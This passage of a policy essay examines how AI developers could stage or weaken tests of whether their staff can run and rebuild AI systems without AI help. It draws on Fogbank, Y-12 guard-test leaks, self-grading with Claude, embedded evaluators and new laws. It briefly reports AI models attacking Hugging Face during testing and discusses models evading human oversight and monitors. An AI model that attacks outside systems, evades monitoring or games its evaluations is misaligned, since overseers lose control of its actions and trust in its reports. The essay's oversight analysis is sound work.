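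NNSA recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. During construction, it planned to practise in the pilot plant. It also considered a substitute that would be easier to make, but dropped the idea partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Yet in its review of work on another warhead, the W87, NNSA warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

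The trial production ran from 2000 until 2003, when the money ran out because NNSA had moved funds from the W76 to programmes with higher priority, including the W87 and the B61 bomb. NNSA paid for more trials in 2004 because it expected the new factory to be late. Staff learned from them that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material, and adjusted the process. But NNSA did less trial work than it had planned, and GAO concluded that the agency had missed opportunities to learn before the factory opened.

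The factory started about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop the substitute after all.

An AI developer's tests could stop in much the same way as these trials did. Other programmes needed the money more urgently, so the trials ended without anyone having to decide that they were useless. The agency then lost practice at a task it had named as a major risk. Past success also made that practice seem less necessary. An AI company whose engineers wrote a training system by hand in 2023 could easily assume that they need less practice to do it again.

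The Fogbank case differs from AI development in other ways. NNSA had no commercial rival, and the money went to other warheads within the agency. The trials were preparation for production, so nobody drew false assurance from passing them. The government had also not made Fogbank for many years, while an AI developer still has its code and logs and probably employs many of the people who worked before coding agents took over. But NNSA got a clear result when the material failed, and a developer that never has to rebuild its models may never get one.

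The missing trials can't explain the whole failure either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management contributed at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The dates support this, because GAO found that the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's.

The audit also gives an example of postponed testing, from the B61 bomb. NNSA's tests departed substantially from the plan that the Defense Department had approved, and the Air Force raised this only when most of the testing was over. NNSA agreed to further tests, but scheduled them to finish after the refurbished bombs had returned to the stockpile. Those tests could still reveal a fault, but too late to keep the affected bombs out of service. Similarly, if a developer moves a reconstitution test from before a model's release to afterward, the result can no longer influence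 the release.

### The prediction that developers will simply skip the tests

If competition were the only pressure on developers, they would probably run no tests at all. Even a staged test takes some effort, since somebody has to choose the tasks, prepare the staff and write the report. A developer has little reason to do this unless a regulator, customer, board or its own employees expect a test. The prediction that tests will become staged and partial therefore depends on enough outside or internal demand to keep developers testing, but not enough to keep the tests realistic and complete.

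Outside testing before releases seems hard for developers to drop openly, because they still give testers access but, by some accounts, for less time. Anthropic could remove its old promise to pause because it had written the promise itself, and it did so openly. A reconstitution test that a developer adopts voluntarily might end the same way, with a public revision and no staged passes.

For now, the record better fits the rival prediction that developers will skip reconstitution tests. Business Today's list of measures from Anthropic's November announcement includes independent testing and embedded evaluators, but no exercise in which staff work without AI. If no frontier developer has held a reconstitution test by the end of 2028, the rival prediction will look right. A company could hold a test in secret, so outsiders would need help to be sure, such as an embedded evaluator who could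 confirm whether one had taken place.

A developer might also run one demanding test and never schedule another. The drift prediction would not cover that case, because it requires three tests. Such a case would suggest that competition ends these tests before anyone has time to make them easier.

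## Advance notice, rehearsal and self-grading

If a developer keeps testing because a regulator or its board expects it to, it could test every component and still learn little. Planners have to decide many details of how to run each test, and they usually have a sensible reason to choose the option that also makes a pass more likely.

### From the date to the report

Managers usually announce the date of a test in advance. A month's notice lets engineers hand over urgent work and keeps the test from clashing with a release. It also gives them a month to relearn what they have forgotten, so the result doesn't show what they could have done on the day of the announcement. How much this matters depends on the event the developer is preparing for. A pause in automated research would probably come with some warning, but an outage or a sudden suspicion about the company's own model would not.

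The planner then picks a team. The engineers who wrote the original system are the least likely to break something, and their colleagues would ask for them in a real emergency. But their success shows little about whether the other engineers could do the same work. If three of a company's 200 engineers wrote the system, a team of eight drawn at random would include none of them about 88% of the time.

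Someone must also choose a task for each component. A crash that the company has already solved is convenient because the examiner knows the answer. But if some of the engineers also know it, the planner can mark diagnosis as covered even though nobody had to work out what caused the crash.

People normally prepare for emergencies by rehearsing, which builds skill when they practice on problems similar to the test. But practicing on the exact test problem mostly raises the score. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits in which rehearsed answers don't count as understanding, and engineers must disclose any answer that relies on something they learned after finishing the work.

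AI-written runbooks are harder to judge, because they let a model help with the test before it starts. At level 3 of the withdrawal boundary, engineers lose their chat assistants. But if an agent has spent the previous month listing likely faults and their fixes, the team can look up much of what it would have asked. Companies have good reasons to let agents write runbooks, since an agent can read the whole code repository and keep the pages current. If a runbook existed before the test was announced, passing with it is fair evidence that staff could handle an outage, because they would still have the file. Passing with a runbook written for the test is not, because nobody would write one just before a surprise failure. Engineers also learn about the system by writing runbooks, and they miss that if an agent writes them.

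The result also depends on how the examiner chooses the faults. Suppose a runbook covers 60% of the faults that occur in practice. If the examiner takes five faults from the runbook's index, the team will have instructions for all of them, but if the examiner draws five real faults at random, the chance that the runbook covers all five is about 8% (0.6⁵).

During the test, a team that gets stuck on the first morning could waste two weeks, so an organiser may offer a hint. The team may also get help from ordinary software, such as a search engine that shows an AI-written answer above its results, or a code editor that completes lines with a model nobody switched off. Unless an observer records this help, readers will assume that the team had no help.

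Planners may leave the pass mark open because nobody knows what to expect from a first test. But if they set it afterwards, they can put it just below whatever the team achieved. Normal output is a poor guide to what to expect, because measures of AI's effect differ widely. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they were right, ten working days without AI would produce less than one normal day's work. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). These figures could both be accurate, since the first describes individual output and the second the company's progress.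 A manager who can choose the measure after the test can make the same result look like a success or a failure.

Finally, developers choose what to report. Busy directors want a short summary, and a full account of weak points could help an attacker. The public version may therefore leave out the advance notice, the hints and the failed attempts, which readers would need to know about to judge a passing result.

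No single choice has to be dishonest, but together they can make a pass almost worthless. Take the realistic drill from the earlier calculation, which capable staff pass 90% of the time and incapable staff 10%. A pass raises a reader's belief that the staff are capable from 50% to 90%. Now suppose that each convenient choice removes a third of whatever chance of failure remains, for both kinds of staff. After one such choice, a pass raises the belief only to 70%. After six, one for each decision from the date to the pass mark:

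Incapable staff pass: 1 − 0.9 × (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.92

Capable staff pass: 1 − 0.1 × (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.99

Belief after a pass: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.92) ≈ 52%

### A two-week rebuild

Suppose a developer gives a month's notice of a level 3 test in which eight engineers will rebuild its training pipeline, the software that feeds in data and runs the training. They will start with an empty code repository and have ten working days. Three of the eight wrote the company's first pipeline by hand in 2023. During the month's notice, an AI agent reads the current pipeline and writes a runbook that explains what order to build the parts in and how to fix 40 known faults.

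The team finishes on the tenth day, and the company announces that its staff rebuilt the pipeline in two weeks without AI. The table lists what happened and what would probably happen if the company held the test without warning, chose eight other engineers and took away the runbook.

| Result | What the arrangements contributed | Surprise test with other staff |
|---|---|---|
| The data loader worked after two days | Little, because most engineers have written one | Probably survives, perhaps a day or two later |
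| Training ran on 1,000 chips by day six | The authors already knew a design that worked | Doubtful within ten days |
| The team restarted a stalled run in 40 minutes | The runbook described the fault and the fix | Would not survive at that speed |
| The team traced a sudden rise in training errors in one day | An author remembered a similar case from 2023 | Unknown |
| The finished code trained a small model as well as the old pipeline does | The arrangements helped staff write it, but anyone can now rerun it | Survives as a fact about this code, but other staff might not finish theirs |
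| The whole job took ten days | Every arrangement saved time | Would not survive |

In an emergency, a developer would most want to know how quickly people can solve unfamiliar problems, but the results on this are, or may be, unreliable. The reliable results concern a routine task and the finished code.

The surprise test could also be too harsh. In a real rebuild, the company would call in the three authors if they still worked there. Suppose each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. After three years, there is a 94% chance that at least one remains, but only a 23% chance that all three do. The company can reasonably count on having one author, so a fair test might include one, but using a runbook written for the test is harder to justify.

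The company could make its announcement accurate by adding a sentence: "The team had a month's notice, three of the original authors and a runbook that an AI agent wrote for the test." A rebuild under those conditions supports the claim that these engineers could rebuild the pipeline during a planned pause, but it doesn't show that the company could do so after discovering overnight that it could not trust its model.

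### What a failure should cost

A manager is more tempted to arrange a pass when failing has worse consequences. Suppose a team has a 40% chance of passing an honest test and a 90% chance of passing an arranged one, and failure delays the next release by four weeks. Arranging the test then cuts the expected delay from 2.4 weeks to 0.4 weeks.

Honest test: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 weeks of delay on average

Arranged test: 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 weeks of delay on average

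Staging the test saves the manager two weeks on average, and the median model stays in the lead for about seven weeks. A duty to disclose failures creates a similar temptation if the manager expects customers or investors to react badly.

If failure has no consequence, the manager has little reason to arrange a pass but also little reason to take the test seriously. Teams will send whoever is free that week, skip practice, and put off repairs in favour of work that has a deadline. The score might not be staged, but it would come from people who weren't trying, and the company would be no better prepared the following year. There is some evidence that accountability improves people's work with automated systems. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

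Under their audits, a failure pauses every release that depends on the audited work until the team has repaired the gap in its understanding, and a unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The engineers face no discipline, and the result doesn't count against them in performance reviews. That should make it easier for an engineer to admit that she doesn't know how her own grader works. But her manager still has to answer for the delay, and since a successful retest ends the pause, he has a reason to ask for an easy one. The scheme is a proposal, so how managers would respond is a guess.

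I expect companies would feel more pressure to arrange a pass if regulators made release depend on a single annual result, because a company could then lose its lead over one bad fortnight.

### What the guards at Y-12 knew

Some guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, once saw a test with real consequences before they took it. Y-12 makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. The contractor's guards practised against mock attackers. Each live exercise cost $50,000 to $85,000, so planners simulated attacks on a computer and tried only some of them with people.

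Simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four attacks in an exercise on 26 June 2003. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, confirmed that two participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others to do. But the inspectors watched the same simulations and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They judged the results "tainted" and unreliable, though they did not establish how many attacks the guards would have won without the preview. The site wanted realistic data for its security plan, so a false result could have led it to underestimate what it needed.

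The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that since the mid-1980s managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced less prepared guards with better ones, and kept extra armed guards on stand-by. Guards allegedly learned the target and the exact number of attackers about three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001. Witnesses also said that guards had put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that register simulated gunshots.

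This wider pattern is less certain than the 2003 finding. The inspectors found the witnesses credible but had no documents to support or refute their accounts, and the two employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything. An official of the contractor, Wackenhut, acknowledged the past use of stand-by guards.

The two employees said Wackenhut trained its guards on the site's most vulnerable areas, which were also the focus of the tests, so a colleague could have mistaken good training for a leak. That is possible, and outsiders would have similar trouble telling preparation from staging at an AI company. Wackenhut also helped plan the exercises in which its own guards took part, and the department evaluated the company's performance when setting its award fee. The inspectors advised officials to consider their findings when deciding the fee, but did not claim that the fee had caused the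 leak.

Test material leaked again at Y-12 in 2012, while the site was under intense scrutiny after a security breach. On the night before a written test of the guards' knowledge, a federal inspector found a copy in a patrol vehicle. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), federal inspectors had asked the contractor that ran the site to check the questions, partly because federal officials at many sites lacked the detailed knowledge to check them. The contractor forwarded the test to the guard company, where an officer circulated it with the answers as a training aid. The guards' supervisors denied any intent to cheat. The Inspector General doubted them but had no direct evidence that they were lying. The inspectors rewrote the test before anyone took it.

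An AI developer would have the same problem with expertise, because few outsiders could write a fair question about its training system, and the insiders who could check the question may work beside the engineers who must answer it. But the guard tests were done for a government customer that set the contractor's fee. A developer that tests itself voluntarily and in private has less to gain from a false pass, at least until outsiders rely on the result.

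### How developers grade themselves

There appears to be no public evidence that a frontier developer has deliberately staged a test of its staff. The closest evidence concerns grading. Developers measure their own use of AI, sometimes with their own models.

For its automation index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Using a model is reasonable with so many records, but both copies of Claude could make the same mistake, such as treating a task as finished because the output looks finished. Five outside experts could check the ratings for the 378 most detailed categories in about two weeks, if each category took an hour.

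Anthropic has disclosed that it lets Claude rate its research, and a company that does this might also let Claude grade a reconstitution test. Claude would then be judging work that the engineers had done without it. The company could not rely on that grade if it had reason to distrust Claude.

Staff surveys have their own weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Chan and colleagues still count staff surveys among the easiest measures for companies to adopt, but suggest that third parties design them.

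Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how much can depend on a judgement close to a threshold. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic said its models did not meet its threshold for additional safeguards, but it was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements, according to a summary on the investing site Webull. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewers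 agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An honest grader could have placed 1.97 above or below "about two", so the disagreement is not evidence of staging. Anthropic also gave METR the private report and let it publish a less favorable interpretation, which a company determined to hide a result would be unlikely to do. The episode still shows why a developer shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it has passed.

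Even when an outside group grades a test, the public may be unable to check the grade. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A developer could give the same reason for withholding the task list from a reconstitution test. Readers would then know that its engineers had passed, but not what they had been able to do.

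## What would push developers toward full tests

A developer would run harder tests if easy ones left it exposed to a loss it cared about. Going without its best models for a few weeks could be such a loss, and AI companies had some experience of this in 2026.

### Interruptions as unplanned tests

One advantage of an interruption over a scheduled test is that nobody chooses the date, the staff or the tasks. The evidence it provides depends on which AI systems staff can still use and whether anyone records what the staff manage to do.

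After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the runs could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

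These restrictions removed models from experiments, but engineers may have kept access to them. OpenAI does not mention withdrawing chat assistants or code completion. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Staff probably lost some of what they would lose at levels 1 and 2 of the withdrawal boundary, and little of what they would lose at level 3.

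OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research", but attributes them to meeting new security standards and gives no figure for what people achieved without the models. Outsiders would struggle to work this out from other records. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* notes that the company did not reply to questions about when the two weeks had begun.

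The September pause came closer to a reconstitution test. OpenAI stopped "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Coding agents use tools, so engineers presumably had none running on the newest models for about 11 days. The wording does not cover older models, so this was roughly a level 1 test. OpenAI's conditions for ending the pause were confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and attacking the system further to look for other weaknesses. Neither condition concerned how well staff could work during the pause, and the company does not appear to have published anything about that.

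Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that US export controls made Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable to customers for several weeks. She does not say whether Anthropic's own staff also lost access. If staff kept access, the suspension tested customers' dependence on the models but not the company's.

Ordinary outages have produced jokes and anecdotes. When Claude failed for a few hours in February 2026, the start-up founder Yuchen Jin joked that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped 90%, and wrote that he had just realised he had not typed a line of code in two months. Hindustan Times' *Founder says productivity across Silicon Valley dropped 90% during brief outage* collects his remarks and similar ones from other users. None of these people describes work inside Anthropic.

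So nobody outside these companies can say whether the interruptions revealed a serious weakness or hardly mattered. OpenAI could probably find out, at least for September. It could compare the code its engineers merged during the 11 days with the code from the weeks before, and check how long faults took to repair. It would also have to ask what engineers had put off until the agents came back, since METR's programmers avoided the tasks that would have shown the largest effect.

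### Whether an interruption makes a company practise

A company that has lost its models for two weeks might train its people or buy a substitute. One user in the Hindustan Times article recommended doing both, by writing without a model one day a week and keeping a backup provider. Keeping a backup is much easier, but it does not improve the user's skill.

OpenAI responded to its July incident by using more AI. Its automated detectors now pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, and it expects models to "soon drive most security work". This may well be the right way to watch thousands of agents, but it adds another system that people would have to do without if they came to distrust the models.

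One detail of the new system does reward human skill. When it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An engineer who can't read the logs therefore costs the company computing time. At the rental prices Denain and Wu use, a six-hour stop on 100,000 chips wastes at least $900,000:

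100,000 chips × 6 hours × $1.50 = $900,000

Avoiding one such stop would justify a good deal of practice. Staff would practice diagnosis, which is likely to be a hard part of rebuilding without AI, but they would only diagnose alarms. OpenAI could also reduce unnecessary stops by improving the automated investigators, which would give staff less practice.

A similar calculation shows how far self-interest could justify a larger test. Suppose a company would lose three-quarters of its output during a month without AI, and what it learned from a test would halve that loss.

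Output saved if the loss occurs: 1/12 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 3.1% of a year's output

In the earlier example, ten people working without AI for six months used 0.5% of a year's staff time. On average, that test saves more staff time than it uses if the chance of a month without AI is above about 16% a year (0.5 ÷ 3.1). A two-day test of the whole company uses 0.8%, so the chance would have to be above about 26%.

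No developer is known to have lost every model for a month in any of the events of 2026, so they don't establish that the chance is that high. A pause that leaves older models running would reduce output by much less than three-quarters, so preparing for it is less useful. The calculation also leaves out the worst case, in which a developer can no longer trust any model and finds that nobody can repair its systems. The loss might then be far more than a month's work, and other people might bear much of it. A company weighing only its own losses will tend to prepare for short interruptions with a small test of the run claim, and it has much less reason to test the rebuild claim.

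### Outside evaluators

An embedded evaluator could ask for a test that the company did not want to run. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and both have started doing so.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six team members have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. It can redact some information, including customer data and certain details of model architecture. The architecture details could matter for a rebuild claim, because readers would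 want to know whether staff had rebuilt the current design or a simpler one.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The table draws on the scopes of work quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and summarised in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

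| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Nearest it comes to staff ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Asks staff how much AI speeds up their work |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring system | Tests whether monitoring catches bad behaviour |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Talks to researchers whom OpenAI selects |
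| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Debugs training runs for OpenAI's researchers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Talks to researchers whom OpenAI has approved |

None of these published scopes covers what staff could do without AI. METR has come closest, in its earlier 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR's informal polls and interviews there produced an estimate that staff were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months before with an earlier model. Staff who have hardly worked without AI in that time are guessing how productive they would be without it. METR would get a firmer estimate if it had a few engineers do a task both with and without AI, and its team could arrange this because it already works in the building.

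OpenAI's terms would make such a test harder. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company approves individual members of the research teams in many cases and can choose which staff they speak to. A developer with that power could send the engineers who wrote the original training system and keep back everyone who joined later. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, assessors may ask to talk to other employees and the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that no assessor could read the company's internal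 Slack, where employees discuss their work.

An engineer might privately tell Apollo's team that nobody on her shift could debug the scheduler without an AI agent. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could still report the refusal and explain how that limited the findings. The rule protects the public from unverified claims and the company from embarrassment, but a timed exercise would produce evidence that didn't depend on anyone's word.

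OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole, but after a failed reconstitution test it could let the company train its staff, repeat the test and present the pass beside the failure. That would be an improvement if the second test used new problems, but reusing the same ones would make it mostly for show.

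An evaluator with a large contract to protect also has some of the same reasons as a manager to prefer an easy test. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator, for the work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from evaluators who think embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

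The more basic obstacle is that evaluators mostly check claims that developers have made. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This method would work well for a claim that staff can rebuild an AI system without AI help, because an evaluator trying to falsify it would focus on the hard components. But if a developer claims nothing about what its staff can do, the evaluator has nothing to check. That would change if a developer's safety case, its written argument that a system is safe enough, relied on people taking over from a model they no longer trusted. An evaluator could then reasonably ask to see them do it.

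### What the laws require

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit checks whether a company has met its obligations, so the auditor has no reason to test whether staff can work without AI unless an obligation covers it.

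The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. An evaluator examining staff ability would need all three, but the duty does not by itself require anyone to examine staff ability.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A reconstitution test would fit naturally in that part of the framework, but the Act lets developers choose their measures. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies largely on published safety plans and incident reports.

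These duties cover models and safety plans, and do not name unaided staff work as something to test. But a law that holds developers to their own plans could enforce a test that a developer had promised. If a company wrote an annual rebuild into its framework, quietly skipping it would become risky. The company would have to carry out the rebuild or publicly change the framework, as Anthropic did when it revised its pause commitment.

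The drawback is that companies are less willing to make promises that can be enforced. A lawyer who sees "we will rebuild our training pipeline without AI every year" in a draft will probably suggest "we will periodically review staff readiness" instead, which a company could satisfy with a slide presentation lasting one morning. Such a law would require a company to test the hard components only if its promise names them.

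Litigation also gives developers reasons both for and against running full tests. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. A company facing that accusation would benefit from strong evidence that its staff can take over from its AI. But the record of a failed test would help the other side, so the company's lawyers may prefer not to run a full test.

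A legislature could require developers to run a test. None of IFP's 23 recommendations on automated AI research calls for this. IFP does recommend that Congress require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of such research, and that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines for rapid improvements in AI. A modest test would meet several of IFP's criteria for such measures. One criterion is that a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. A modest test would meet it because practice at repairing systems by hand would be useful in any serious outage, but a full rebuild costing hundreds of millions of dollars would not.

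### A rule for every developer

A company that runs a test loses ground to its competitors if they don't run one too. If every leading company spent the same four weeks on a test, they would all be delayed and their order would hardly change. Each would still gain by cheating, so someone would have to check that every company was really doing the test.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 applies this reasoning to slowing AI development. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone. The companies therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

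That wish gives governments their own reason to care about reconstitution tests, because a government planning for a pause in AI-driven research should want to know what researchers could still do during it. The letter does not call for such a test, but the tools it does call for could include one.

Executives have talked about coordination without agreeing on much. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries, according to Forlini. Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary safety pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected consensus to be difficult. Two weeks without AI assistance would be a much smaller commitment than a pause, and agreeing to it might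 give developers practice at reaching agreements.

The same rule would reduce some developers' output more than others'. Suppose two developers both work without AI for two weeks. AI normally makes staff four times as productive at the first developer and twice as productive at the second.

First developer: 2 × (1 − 1/4) = 1.5 weeks of output lost

Second developer: 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1 week of output lost

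The developer that relies more on AI loses half a week more, and its staff need testing most. It will probably argue for a shorter test or a weaker withdrawal boundary. It would also have a lot of influence over the rule, since the company that automates fastest may well be in the lead.

Companies writing a rule together may also settle on a test that all of them can pass. A shared rule would remove the competitive penalty for running a long test, which makes one easier to accept, but failing would still be embarrassing and computing would still cost money. A common test would therefore probably be longer than one a company would hold alone, but it would include the hard components only if someone other than the companies chose the tasks.

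A developer could partly check that a rival has withdrawn its AI. If a whole company stopped using its models internally, the load on its servers should fall, and an inspector with access to the usage records could see the drop. Those records would not show an engineer asking a public chatbot on her phone, so an observer would have to be in the room to catch that.

### Companies that break their own systems

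The best evidence against the prediction comes from software companies that already run realistic failure tests on live systems. No law required them to start, and their tests became harder over time.

Google began its disaster recovery testing programme, DiRT, in 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, described it in 2012 as an annual company-wide exercise lasting several days, in which organisers deliberately cause failures in important systems and business processes. It started with technical teams and expanded to departments such as finance, security and human resources. In one scenario, an earthquake cuts off the California headquarters, and staff elsewhere have to keep services running without their colleagues there. This is close to a reconstitution test, because the organisers take away help that people normally depend on and see who can manage without it.

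Netflix chose to test frequently. Around 2010 it wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers can respond. It later added exercises that move all its traffic out of one region of Amazon's cloud, where its service runs. When Amazon had a serious regional failure in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited those exercises. Other experiments deliberately cause faults for a small share of users and compare those users with a similar group whose service is left alone.

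Four conditions keep this affordable, and an AI developer meets only some of them.

| Condition | Netflix's servers | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The damage stays small | Thousands of interchangeable servers | Easy for one engineer's AI account, hard for a training run that works as a single job |
| The test can stop quickly | Traffic returns within minutes | Staff get their tools back at once, but a spoiled run must restart from a saved copy |
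| The result appears quickly | Engineers watch how many videos start each second | A diagnosis can take days, and judging a rebuilt model takes weeks |
| The real failure is common | Servers fail all the time | Chips fail all the time, but no developer is known to have lost every model it trusts |

The last row probably matters most. Netflix would have suffered server failures whether or not it tested, so each test mainly moved a failure to a more convenient hour. An engineer who ignored Chaos Monkey would soon have had the same problem at night. But a developer that never tests its claim that it can rebuild AI without AI help may go for decades without having to rebuild, and during that time the manager who skipped the test will look prudent.

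The comparison works much better for the run claim, because serving systems resemble Netflix's. They have many interchangeable machines, and customers notice immediately when the service fails. A company could also apply the method to people by switching off AI for a few randomly chosen engineers each day. If ten of 1,000 engineers worked without AI each day, the company would lose about 0.75% of its output, assuming AI makes people four times as productive. Each engineer would have two or three such days a year. The total loss of output would be about the same as in the two-day test of the whole company, and nobody would have a month to prepare. Colleagues could still pass on answers from their own assistants, so the method would not show how the company would manage if everyone lost AI at once.

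These examples have a bias that is hard to correct, because companies write about programmes they are proud of. A company whose drills were reduced to filling in a form once a year has no reason to publish the story. The examples of Google, Netflix and Meta show that tests can become harder without a legal duty, but not how often this happens.

They do suggest where to expect it among AI developers. Services go down and runs stall often, so a company that neglects practice at restarting and repairing them will suffer the consequences within months. If pauses like OpenAI's become regular, the same may become true of working without the newest model. No regular failures would expose a mistaken claim that a company can rebuild its AI without AI, so a full test of that claim will probably need an outsider with the power to insist on it.

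## Test rules that keep the hard parts in

An outsider who can insist on a test still has to decide how to run it. The seven rules proposed here, fixed before the first test, would block most of the ways a developer could make the test easier. Nobody appears to have tried them as a set at an AI company.

| Rule | Main pressure it resists | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree a register of components beforehand | Reliance on AI-built tools | Staff leaving out tasks they don't want to do without AI |
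| 2. Fix the withdrawal boundary and check it against access logs | Reliance on AI-built tools | Help from a model that nobody reports |
| 3. Draw the components at random | Compute cost and the cost of failing | Planners choosing the cheap or safe components |
| 4. Give short notice | The cost of failing | A month of relearning and rehearsal |
| 5. Use staff other than the authors | The cost of failing | A few experts passing on behalf of everyone |
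| 6. Have an outsider grade the test | Competition and the cost of failing | Managers lowering the pass mark to protect a release |
| 7. Publish every exclusion with its reason | Compute cost and competition | Planners quietly dropping whatever is slow or expensive |

### The register and the boundary

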